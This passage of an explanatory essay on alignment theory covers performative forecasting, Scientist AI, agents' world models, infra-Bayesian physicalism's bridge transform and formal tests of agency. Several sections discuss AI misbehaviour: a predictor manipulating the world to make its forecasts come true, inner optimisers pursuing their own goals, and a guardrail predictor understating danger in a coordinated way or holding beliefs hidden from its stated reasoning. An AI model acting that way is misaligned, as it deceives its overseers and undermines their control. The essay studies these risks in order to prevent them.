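Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true. If the system keeps relearning from the results, a first forecast of 50 per cent drifts down to 10, and one of 70 per cent drifts up to 90. Whether the bank is likely to survive may therefore depend on the system's first guess.

If the system instead minimises its squared error after publication, its best option is to announce that a run is certain. This makes the actual probability 94.6 per cent and the expected error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent. Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed alternatives for yes-or-no questions that avoid this. Oesterheld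 and colleagues showed that for such questions a suitable rule can make the best report arbitrarily close to honest, if the forecaster's influence is bounded. They proved that this is impossible in general when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there are when predicting a camera frame.

Hibbard's learner has no incentive to exaggerate, because its score depends only on past data. But if it reports repeatedly, its forecasts can still drift in the same way as the displayed forecasts.

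### Computation as an action

Proposition 2 treats the search as pure mathematics, but on a real computer it uses electricity and gives off heat. A machine that draws a kilowatt all night warms the room, which could help the person sleep better even though the search has output nothing.

The programs a learner runs may also matter morally, because a search that runs every program up to some length could run some that contain detailed simulations of people, perhaps suffering ones. In her work on how an agent could learn by running programs, Kosoy sets aside the physical side effects and moral weight of the computations, because learning needs unlimited experiments. She suggests that cutting the system off from outside observations during training would make it unlikely that anything inside it could learn to mount a cyberattack. Hibbard's learner can't be protected this way, since its only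 input is observations of the world.

A good model of people must also contain some planning, because people plan. This is harmless as long as the planning only serves to predict what the modelled person does. The worry is an inner optimiser, a part of the learned system that pursues its own goal and selects the system's outputs to achieve it. An approximate learner could acquire one during training. Even an exact search might select a program containing a simulated attacker, which a later section covers.

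### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, the most developed current proposal for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. It would assist researchers and block another AI's proposed action when the probability of harm is too high. It isn't meant to supply an agent with a utility function, but it has to solve the same problem as Hibbard's learner.

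Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users, and that one built to maximise its long-run accuracy could improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable. They therefore train it on a fixed dataset and give it no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. In the bank example, this question has a single answer, but the newspaper can't print it as a forecast because it describes a world where nobody reads it. If the imagined situation contradicts everything the system has learned, that situation has zero probability, and any answer satisfies the training objective.

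*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a closed history to the whole training process. The paper calls training "consequence-invariant" if it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out, for example, choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out in use.

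The paper also proposes labelling the data so that "someone wrote X" stays distinct from "X is true". The predictor then treats a writer's goals as facts to explain, whereas a system trained to continue the text might imitate them. The same distinction would help with a person who says they are comfortable only to be polite. The paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

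Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors that random initialisation would produce among predictors with about the same training error, whatever that error is. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

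This is the paper's answer to the worry about inner optimisers. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor behind a guardrail would have to understate the danger either by a very large amount or in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare at every level of error and that training never rewards them for their effects. The argument for a small R is plausible. C is harder to assess, because training strongly favours accurate predictors, and accurate prediction of scheming people might require machinery that could also scheme. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and the case for a low limit rests on training never directly rewarding danger. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its stated reasoning.

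To handle performative prediction, the 2026 paper has the predictor treat each published answer as an intervention and work out its consequences. If several answers would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. This code could pick the 10 per cent forecast and save the bank. But making that choice requires judging which outcome is better, and a first-stage learner is supposed to work before anyone has given the system human values.

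The history also stops being closed between training runs, because Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of one predictor's answers into the dataset for the next. The later predictor can separate a forecast's effect from other causes if the dataset records each forecast and the forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to those causes. Otherwise, it can't tell them apart, as with the lamp and the timer.

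The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that needs its own safety measures.

### Models inside agents

The two-stage design assumes that a system can have a world model without being an agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the other direction, that an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain a world model.

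Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, someone who knows only how the agent responds to goals can estimate P with an error of at most:

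√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. The method offers the agent pairs of goals that it can't pursue together. The agent's choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability.

In tests on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. Richens and colleagues proved that this result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even an optimal one may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

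The theorem doesn't imply that a system with a world model must pursue goals, so it doesn't rule out Hibbard's first-stage learner. It counts against trying to make the second-stage agent safe by withholding knowledge of the world, since an agent that can carry out long and varied plans will have that knowledge anyway. The theorem is less informative about models of people, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state, and people's preferences are hidden. It also assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

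Richens and colleagues also point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, with no further contact with the environment. Anyone who obtains the learner's report can therefore add a planner and their own goal, without waiting for the second stage to derive a goal from the modelled humans.

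## Working out which computations a modelled world contains

The second stage has to find the people in the model before it can derive a goal from them. If the learner's program simulates a person in a room in detail, it consists of a very long list of numbers and a rule for updating them. The person is a pattern spread across billions of these numbers, and the pattern moves to different numbers when the person crosses the room. Nothing marks where the pattern begins or ends.

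The format can vary too. One program might store the position of every particle, another the strength of fields at points on a grid, and a third a compressed version of either. All three could produce the same camera frames. A method for finding people has to work on whichever program the learner selects, which nobody knows in advance.

### What it costs to find the camera

The learner faces a version of this problem even before the search for the person begins, because it has to find its own camera. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not pixels, so a hypothesis that predicts camera frames also needs a bridge rule, which locates the camera in the modelled world and translates the physical state there into pixels.

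Physical theories can be short and elegant, but Kosoy told Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that this translation is "something monstrous". She and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism with her, think a bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. Under the universal prior, a 500-bit bridge rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 2^(−500).

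An ideal learner makes up a 500-bit disadvantage after roughly 500 bits' worth of bad predictions by the competing hypotheses, and a camera supplies that much data almost at once. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may find the disadvantage far harder to overcome. Suppose a machine gets a reward only when it types a secret password of n binary digits. The password takes n bits to describe, but finding it by trial and error can take 2^n attempts, which is about a million for 20 digits.

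Bridge rules also give the camera an importance it shouldn't have. Suppose someone hangs a towel over the lens and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics works normally until every pixel is black, at which point a fundamental constant doubles. A hypothesis that already contains a bridge rule can refer to the pixels very briefly. If the exception adds only 10 bits, this hypothesis gets about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation counts against it until the towel goes up. Stated in terms of particles, the exception would require a description of this one camera and would be far too long to take seriously. (Attackers can exploit bridge rules as well, as a later section explains.)

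Even a perfect bridge rule could be used to locate only the camera. Locating the person in the same way would require another rule that maps the physical state to what the person perceives and does. Somebody would have to write that rule before anyone had seen the program it applies to.

### Reaching people through a channel

Hibbard's list of people and his question-and-answer method avoid this problem because his second-stage agent can find someone without looking inside the program. In effect, a person on the list is whoever replies when the agent speaks to them, which works for a program in any format.

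The channel also doesn't verify who is answering. If Anna's brother usually answers her messages and the model predicts this correctly, the agent will record his ratings as hers. It will make the same mistake with software that Anna uses to draft her replies. Face-to-face questioning would help with both problems, but not with a model that uses a shortcut to imitate her conversation. The channel reaches only people the surrogates have met, or people enough like them for the model to fill in the rest.

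### Recognising a person by recorded data

Another approach is to collect data about a person and define the person as whatever best explains the data. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) uses this idea to state an AI's goal in purely mathematical terms. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a process that would arrive at the right values, rather than specifying the values directly. In Christiano's version, the process is a particular person reflecting for a very long time with vast computing power. To define that person, the designers record a large amount of data about the person's brain and weight the programs that reproduce the data by simplicity. Those programs then determine what the person would do in situations that never arise, including the long reflection.

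Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences".

One difficulty comes from the simplicity measure. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) examined the risks of specifying humans by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The shortest program that reproduces a set of brain recordings might simulate a whole universe from simple laws and then locate the recording equipment in it, rather than model the brain. That program would predict the equipment's readings perfectly, including the noise after an electrode came loose. But it has no input for a new question to the person, so anyone who wanted to ask one would first have to decide how to alter the simulated universe.

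Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, uses data that the designers create for the purpose. A person receives a file containing a question, works on it for a fixed period and saves the answer in a second file. QACI defines the AI's goal by searching the world program for places where a simple decoding rule turns the program's state into exactly those files, so nobody has to locate the person who does the thinking. The definition then replaces the question with a different one, runs the program forward and reads the new answer.

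Accidental matches are extremely unlikely if the file is long and random. There are fewer than 2^501 decoding rules of up to 500 bits, if each rule includes the place to look. Each has a 2^(−8,000) chance of producing a random file of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), so the chance that any of them produces it is below 2^(−7,499). A rule could contain the file itself, but it would then be about 8,000 bits long, and the preference for simple rules would all but exclude it.

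Real copies are harder to exclude than accidental ones. The same file may be on the disk, in memory and in a backup, and replacing the backup doesn't change which question the person answers. No computer could simulate a universe until the file turned up, so an AI would also have to estimate the result of the search without carrying it out.

Both proposals work only for a person the designers know and have prepared data about. Kosoy wants the AI to find its user and itself without that help.

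### Asking what would change

Kosoy and Appel propose a test for whether a modelled world runs a given program. By this test, the world runs the program if the physical world would be different if the program's output were different.

For example, a program that tests whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime outputs yes. If it output no, the world would have been different, because volunteers tested this number in 2018 and announced that it was prime. Their computers would have displayed a different result, and they would not have made the announcement. For a number of similar size that nobody has ever tested, the world would be the same whether the output were yes or no.

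We can apply the test to a person by treating them as a program that takes a history of sights and sounds as input and outputs what they do next. Suppose the person in the room has been sitting in a draught for an hour, and the program outputs a request to shut the window. If the output had been to put on a jumper, the window would have stayed open and the air would have become colder. The modelled world therefore contains this person in this situation. Changing the output of a program that describes somebody who doesn't exist would change nothing in that world.

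The thermostat's rule also passes the test, because the room would be colder if the rule's output at 18 degrees were "heater off". The test produces a huge catalogue of running programs, and the machine needs the agency score to find the agents among them.

### Hypotheses about physics and programs together

The test requires hypotheses that cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel write Φ for the set of possible physical histories and Γ for the set of ways the programs' outputs could turn out. For a single yes-or-no program, Γ is {0, 1}, and for ten such programs it has 1,024 elements. Most elements of Γ contain mathematical errors, such as 7 × 9 = 42. The theory needs them because the test considers outputs that the programs don't actually produce.

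Φ can differ between hypotheses, consisting of quantum fields in one and tennis balls in another, while Γ stays the same. Each hypothesis links Φ to Γ, for instance by making the number on a calculator's screen equal the output of the program the calculator runs. The machine starts with a simplicity prior over all such links and learns from experience which ones hold.

The theory represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This approach comes from infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by Kosoy and Appel. *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for the "nonrealizable setting", where the truth may not be among the learner's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that no learner's hypotheses can cover every possible environment. A machine that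 is part of the world it models can hardly avoid this problem, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the machine.

Ordinary Bayesian learning can go badly wrong in this setting. Suppose the machine asks the person two questions a day. The person says they are comfortable on 80 per cent of days and that they slept well on 40 per cent. The machine has two hypotheses:

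| | Comfortable | Slept well |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Hypothesis B | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Truth | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |

Each day, A gains about 0.28 bits on B from the question about comfort and loses about 1.05 bits from the question about sleep. The machine therefore assigns more and more probability to B and ends up wrong about comfort, even though A, one of its starting hypotheses, was exactly right about comfort.

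An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can set the probability of comfort at 80 per cent and leave the probability of sleep open, by including every distribution that agrees about comfort. Economists call such openness Knightian uncertainty. For each action, the machine works out the expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set, then picks the action with the best such result. If the true distribution is in the set, the machine can expect to do at least that well. This guarantee may be weak, because a set broad enough to be sure of including the real world may also include worlds where every action ends in disaster.

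### The bridge transform

The bridge transform is the formal version of the test. It takes a hypothesis about outputs and physical histories and adds a third item, α, the set of outputs that the physical history leaves open. Marcus Ogren explains α in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) with the example of 7 × 9. If every element of α has 63 as the answer, the world runs this multiplication. If some elements have 42 and others 16, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

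The transform returns every belief about outputs, α and physical histories that meets two conditions:

1. The output is always a member of α.
2. If one changes the outputs by any fixed rule, discards the cases where the new output is outside α, and then ignores α, the original hypothesis still allows what is left.

The second condition means that one can change an output freely as long as the physical world leaves it open.

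Suppose a computer in the room runs a yes-or-no program and switches a lamp on if the output is 1. The machine has no information about the output, so its hypothesis allows any distribution over two cases, (0, off) and (1, on). Consider the belief that the output is 0, the lamp is off and α is {0, 1}, meaning that the program isn't running. Changing the output to 1 gives (1, off), which the hypothesis rules out. The belief fails, and the machine can conclude that the program is running. If the lamp were broken and always off, the hypothesis would allow (1, off), and the belief would pass.

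In an intermediate case, the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total. The program therefore runs with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Ordinary Bayesian hypotheses fail here. Suppose that, in the broken lamp example, the hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly 0.5. The natural belief is that the lamp is off, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and α is {0, 1}. Changing every output to 1 gives that output a probability of 1, but the hypothesis allows only 0.5, so the belief fails. The only complete probability distribution that passes has the program running, even though nothing in the room depends on it. An exact probability counts as information about the output, which the transform treats as a sign that the program is running. With Bayesian hypotheses,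 almost every program would therefore count as running, and the test would be useless for finding people.

The order of calculation matters for a similar reason. Suppose the machine isn't sure whether the lamp comes on for 1 or for 0. Under either hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output, so the program is running. But an even mixture of the two allows the lamp to be on half the time whatever the output is, and the program no longer seems to be running. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then combine the results, so Kosoy's protocol has to search for people inside every hypothesis.

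### How the machine finds itself

The transform also replaces the bridge rule. The machine can get access to its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the machine considers different things it might do on seeing one, such as raising its left arm or its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, then the world runs the machine's program with a red room as input, which is what it means for the machine to see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to mention the camera. The towel also loses its special status, because "every pixel is black" is now a complicated statement about particles.

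Someone could run the machine's program on a history that never happened, which would give it false memories. To handle this, the theory has the machine take responsibility for its response to a history only if the world has also run its program on every earlier stage of that history.

The transform shows whether a program is running but not how many copies of it are running. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as two copies of an AI. Two servers running it in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear whether one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors is also two. If a modelled world contained two people with exactly the same minds and experiences, they would likewise count as one under the theory.

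Because each hypothesis has its own Φ, a utility function written in terms of fields would be meaningless under a hypothesis in which the world is made of tennis balls. Kosoy and Appel therefore define utility on the outputs of programs and on which programs are running, so that the user's goals and the AI's can be expressed in the same terms under every hypothesis. But a utility function of this kind can't rank a thing above a simulation of it. As Kosoy acknowledged to Filan, an agent with such a function couldn't prefer a quantum world containing a simulated classical one to a classical world containing a simulated quantum one. Nor can the theory represent a user's preference for real friends over perfectly simulated ones.

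It also follows that if a machine simulates the person in detail to find out how they would react to a misfortune, it makes that misfortune happen to them. Ogren points out that a rough estimate avoids this. The machine can conclude that the person would hate a freezing room without running the whole computation of them hating it.

### Programs that always agree

The volunteers who tested 2^82,589,933 − 1 for primality used a method designed for numbers of that form. The general-purpose AKS algorithm would take far too long on a number with nearly 25 million digits, and nobody has run it on this one. But both methods are provably correct, so they always agree. If a machine's model of the world includes this fact, then AKS can't give a different answer in that model unless the volunteers' computers did too, so AKS counts as running.

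Martín Soto raised this objection to PreDCA in 2022, using two programs as an example. One searches for a proof that a formal system is consistent, and the other searches for a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other can't, so changing the output of either changes the world even if only one is running. Soto concluded that the test finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about, which may not be the programs the world runs. He doubted that anyone could fix this without changing the theory substantially, because an agent that ignored such logical links would fail at basic mathematics.

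The test also needs the links to find people at all. A simulation of the room has no subroutine for the person. It updates particles, and the person's program affects the result only because, as a matter of mathematics, the particles in that region carry out the same computation.

Soto took the point further with a more troubling case, in which a computer in a room gives a person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the formal system. Another program simulates the room and outputs whether the person screamed. That output is logically tied to the output of a plain search for a proof of consistency. Soto asked whether a computer that runs only the plain search therefore contains a person who may be in pain.

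Kosoy replied that it doesn't. A person in the room would involve many other outputs, covering everything they did from moment to moment, whereas the plain search settles a single bit, so the bridge transform wouldn't report those other outputs as running. Soto accepted this. The reply seems right for people, since it is hard to see how a world could contain information about all of a person's responses unless something in it was carrying out the person's computation. For programs that only answer yes or no, the test still can't be used to tell which of several equivalent programs is running. That matters less for value learning, because Kosoy is willing to count any program functionally equivalent to a person as that person.

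### When more computation can never be worse

Under the monotonicity principle in the original theory, an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. This is the strange constraint on values that Kosoy reports having solved in later notes.

The constraint comes from the bridge transform. In the broken lamp example, the belief that the program is running and the belief that it isn't both pass the test. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might show that it is. For example, a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out finer structure that is running the program, whatever the program is. The machine prepares for the worst case, which is always that the program runs if the machine prefers that it not run.

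Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let L be the loss, which is lower for better outcomes. The principle requires:

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

Suppose the agent finds the green room so unpleasant that it would rather have no experience at all. The intended losses in the table then break the rule, because the loss for green is higher than the loss for neither. We get the losses the agent can act on by replacing each intended loss with the highest loss that could apply if more computations were running than the agent can detect.

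| Experiences running | Intended loss | Loss the agent can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 1 | 6 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Preventing the green room should lower the loss from 10 to 5. But the loss stays at 10 because the agent can never rule out that the experience is happening anyway, so it has no reason to prevent the green room.

An AI that used the theory to represent human values would always treat the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, and would never count adding a separate world full of misery as making things worse, though most people think some lives are worse than no life at all. Kosoy and Appel's favoured explanation for this conflict was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. But an AI that serves humans has to represent the values they have. Kosoy told Filan that she didn't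 think anyone had a really good understanding of the problem.

### The 2025 revision

Ogren's 2025 post removes the constraint with mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. It renames the original version the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative transform keeps only those of the liberal transform's beliefs in which α is as large as possible, so that no more computation is running than the hypothesis requires. Some further steps make the result consistent again. In the broken lamp example, the liberal transform allows the program to be running, while the conservative one rules this out. An agent using the conservative transform can therefore prefer that a program not run, and act on that preference.

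Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this kind when they first published the theory. They called it easy, but worried that it would spoil the way the transform handles refinement and might damage the agent's ability to learn. Under the liberal transform, narrowing a hypothesis can only narrow the conclusions about what is running. Ogren confirms that the conservative transform lacks this property and gives a small counterexample, with one program and one possible physical history. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the transform gives the confident conclusion that physics and computation are unrelated. If the hypothesis is then narrowed to a single output, the transform gives the conclusion that the program is running, which the first conclusion had ruled out.

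This could be a problem when the machine is looking for people. If a hypothesis describes the room only by its temperature and the position of the window, and its links to program outputs are just as coarse, the conservative transform may conclude that nobody is there, whereas the liberal transform would leave the question open. So although the revised theory can represent the wish that nobody suffer, an agent using it may conclude too quickly that nobody is suffering.

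Ogren regards the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Researchers would like to prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start, but they haven't settled on a definition of regret for physicalist agents. No one has shown that the conservative transform is the only one with the properties it ought to have, either. Finding a list of such properties that only one transform satisfies would be a good reason to trust that transform.

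David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, doubts more broadly that the theory describes the AI systems people will build. Kosoy guesses that sufficiently advanced agents will reason in roughly this way, and that the theory will offer insight into systems that only approximate it. Matolcsi finds it easy to imagine that the first AI systems able to destroy the world won't be coherent enough for that. Kosoy's protocol depends less on her guess than her wider research does, because its designers would build the AI to follow the theory. They would still need an algorithm that can do so. With a prior as broad as Solomonoff's, the calculation is uncomputable. Kosoy has preliminary results suggesting that some much simpler priors would be manageable, but those priors are far too simple to contain a person.

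## Telling agents apart from other programs

Most of the running programs in the catalogue, such as the software in the machine's camera, do not pursue goals. The second stage has to find the few that do.

The main proposals build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in treating something as an agent when this helps us predict it. We can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, or by treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever serves its goals. In the formal versions, a program is an agent to the degree that a simple goal explains its behaviour better than a description without goals does.

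*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposed moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo is clearly easier to describe by its goal. Winning at Go takes a few words to state, whereas a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

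### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues' test takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns the probability that the system is an agent. It considers two groups of explanations. In the first, the system is a device, meaning a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. In the second, the system is an agent with a goal and a model of its environment, and the test uses planning to find the actions that best serve that goal. Because real agents make mistakes, the test assumes that an agent usually picks a best action but picks another at some error rate.

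Let D be the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the devices, and A the same average over all the agents. If both groups start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was in the square ahead.

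Suppose the triangle moves ten squares right through empty space, and each step is the only best move towards the blue balloon. An agent heading for that balloon would do this with probability 1/11, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. Blue is one of four equally likely goals, so A is about 1/44. The paper's formula for the devices gives D = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent. It isn't higher because "keep going right" also describes the path well.

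The longer paths that Orseau and colleagues tried gave clearer results:

| Behaviour | More likely | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Takes the fastest route to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
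| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A rule for turning explains the second path without any goal, though someone watching might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The slow route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of agency than the fast route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. Neither the agents nor the devices explain random movement well, but the test has to divide all the probability between them, and the devices happened to fit slightly better.

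In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent explanation with a single fixed goal did far worse than the device explanation. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, it did far better. People often change their minds, so a test that doesn't allow for this could mistake them for devices.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a record of behaviour can't show whether a good result was an accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects.

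Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenters then lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it switches to going left, its choice depended on where the cheese was.

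Further experiments show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which means its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It takes the results of experiments on a chosen set of variables and on the rules that govern them, and produces a diagram that marks which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which of these belong to the same agent. They proved that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent learns about each change and responds optimally.

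By this definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent. If someone rewired its heater to cool the air, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a heater that cools. Likewise, the training process of a reinforcement learner counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts.

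A second-stage agent could run such experiments inside its model. But someone would have to decide which parts of an unfamiliar program count as variables, and the modelled person would have to find out about each change.

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of Orseau and colleagues' test. The first is that no goal could describe a single yes-or-no choice more briefly than the choice itself. This is true, but it matters little for people, who make many choices. The second is that the test could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since it is based only on what a system actually does. This criticism seems weaker, because "stay put" is a very simple device. The test would go wrong only if a complicated pattern of behaviour happened to serve a simple goal, which is very unlikely.

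### Doing better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. By then, MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, were among the critics of the earlier algorithm, which gives different answers for the same system depending on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as rules.

The new measure takes a causal model, a choice of which variables are decisions, and a utility function. (If nobody knows the utility function, it can search a whole class of them for the one that gives the highest score.) It then predicts what a system with that utility function would do:

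probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, the system acts at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. This formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming that the system is as random as its level of success allows. The measure uses the β that best predicts the system's actions. The score is the average log-probability of those actions at that β, minus their average log-probability under random guessing.

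For example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

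The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. One experiment added random moves to good policies to make them worse. The score for the true goal was 2.4 when one move in ten was random and 0.2 when half were. When the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, using a small neural network, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9.

In a second experiment, they used optimal policies and enlarged the goal region:

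| Goal squares | Score for the true goal | Score when the algorithm searches for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and the network could find a narrower goal that fitted this behaviour better than the official one. With one goal square, the search should have scored at least 37.8, since the true goal was among its options. It fell short because this kind of search can get stuck, so its scores are only lower bounds.

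However, the measure compares a goal with random guessing, not with the best goal-free description. If heating is the only best action whenever the room is cold, a thermostat that always heats a cold room gets the highest possible score. A stone would also get the highest score for the goal of staying put, if one treated staying put as a choice. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem with the stone by leaving a system's own actions out of the goals they consider. This works when the researcher knows what else the system might care about, but the score will be misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out the variable that matters. They also mention penalising complicated goals as another solution.

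### A stone and a person

Kosoy's score uses that penalty. Its inputs are a program, treated as a policy that says how to respond to every possible history, and a prior over policies, which says how likely each one is to come up at random. For a program G and a utility function U, the 2022 version is:

score = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as G by U) − K(U)

The first term is large if few policies do as well as G. The second subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal U. A program's agency score is the largest value of this difference over all utility functions.

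An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose each program makes 20 choices between 0 and 1, so there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. The stone always outputs 0. The goal "output zeros" takes 3 bits to state, and every other policy does worse at it. The person's choices look irregular but keep the room comfortable. That goal takes 5 bits to state, and 16 policies do at least as well at it.

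If all policies are equally likely, a random policy matches the stone with probability 1/2²⁰ and the person with probability 16/2²⁰, or 1/2¹⁶, so the stone beats the person. Now suppose that a policy of n bits has probability 2^(−n), which makes simple policies more likely. "Always output 0" takes 3 bits, so a random policy matches the stone with probability 1/8. If each of the person's 16 policies takes 17 bits, their total probability is 16/2¹⁷, or 1/2¹³.

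| | Stone | Person |
|---|---|---|
| All policies equally likely | 20 − 3 = 17 | 16 − 5 = 11 |
| Simple policies more likely | 3 − 3 = 0 | 13 − 5 = 8 |

The simplicity prior also deals with the old difficulty that any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal "do exactly what it did". Stating this goal requires describing the behaviour, so the goal is about as long as the policy, which is 17 bits for the person. A random policy matches the person's exact choices with probability 1/2¹⁷, so this goal scores 17 − 17 = 0, far below the goal of comfort.

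Suppose all policies are equally likely, and a 10,000-bit program reproduces all of the million choices someone makes. The goal of acting exactly like that program would score 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000, which could well be higher than the score of anything the person actually wants.

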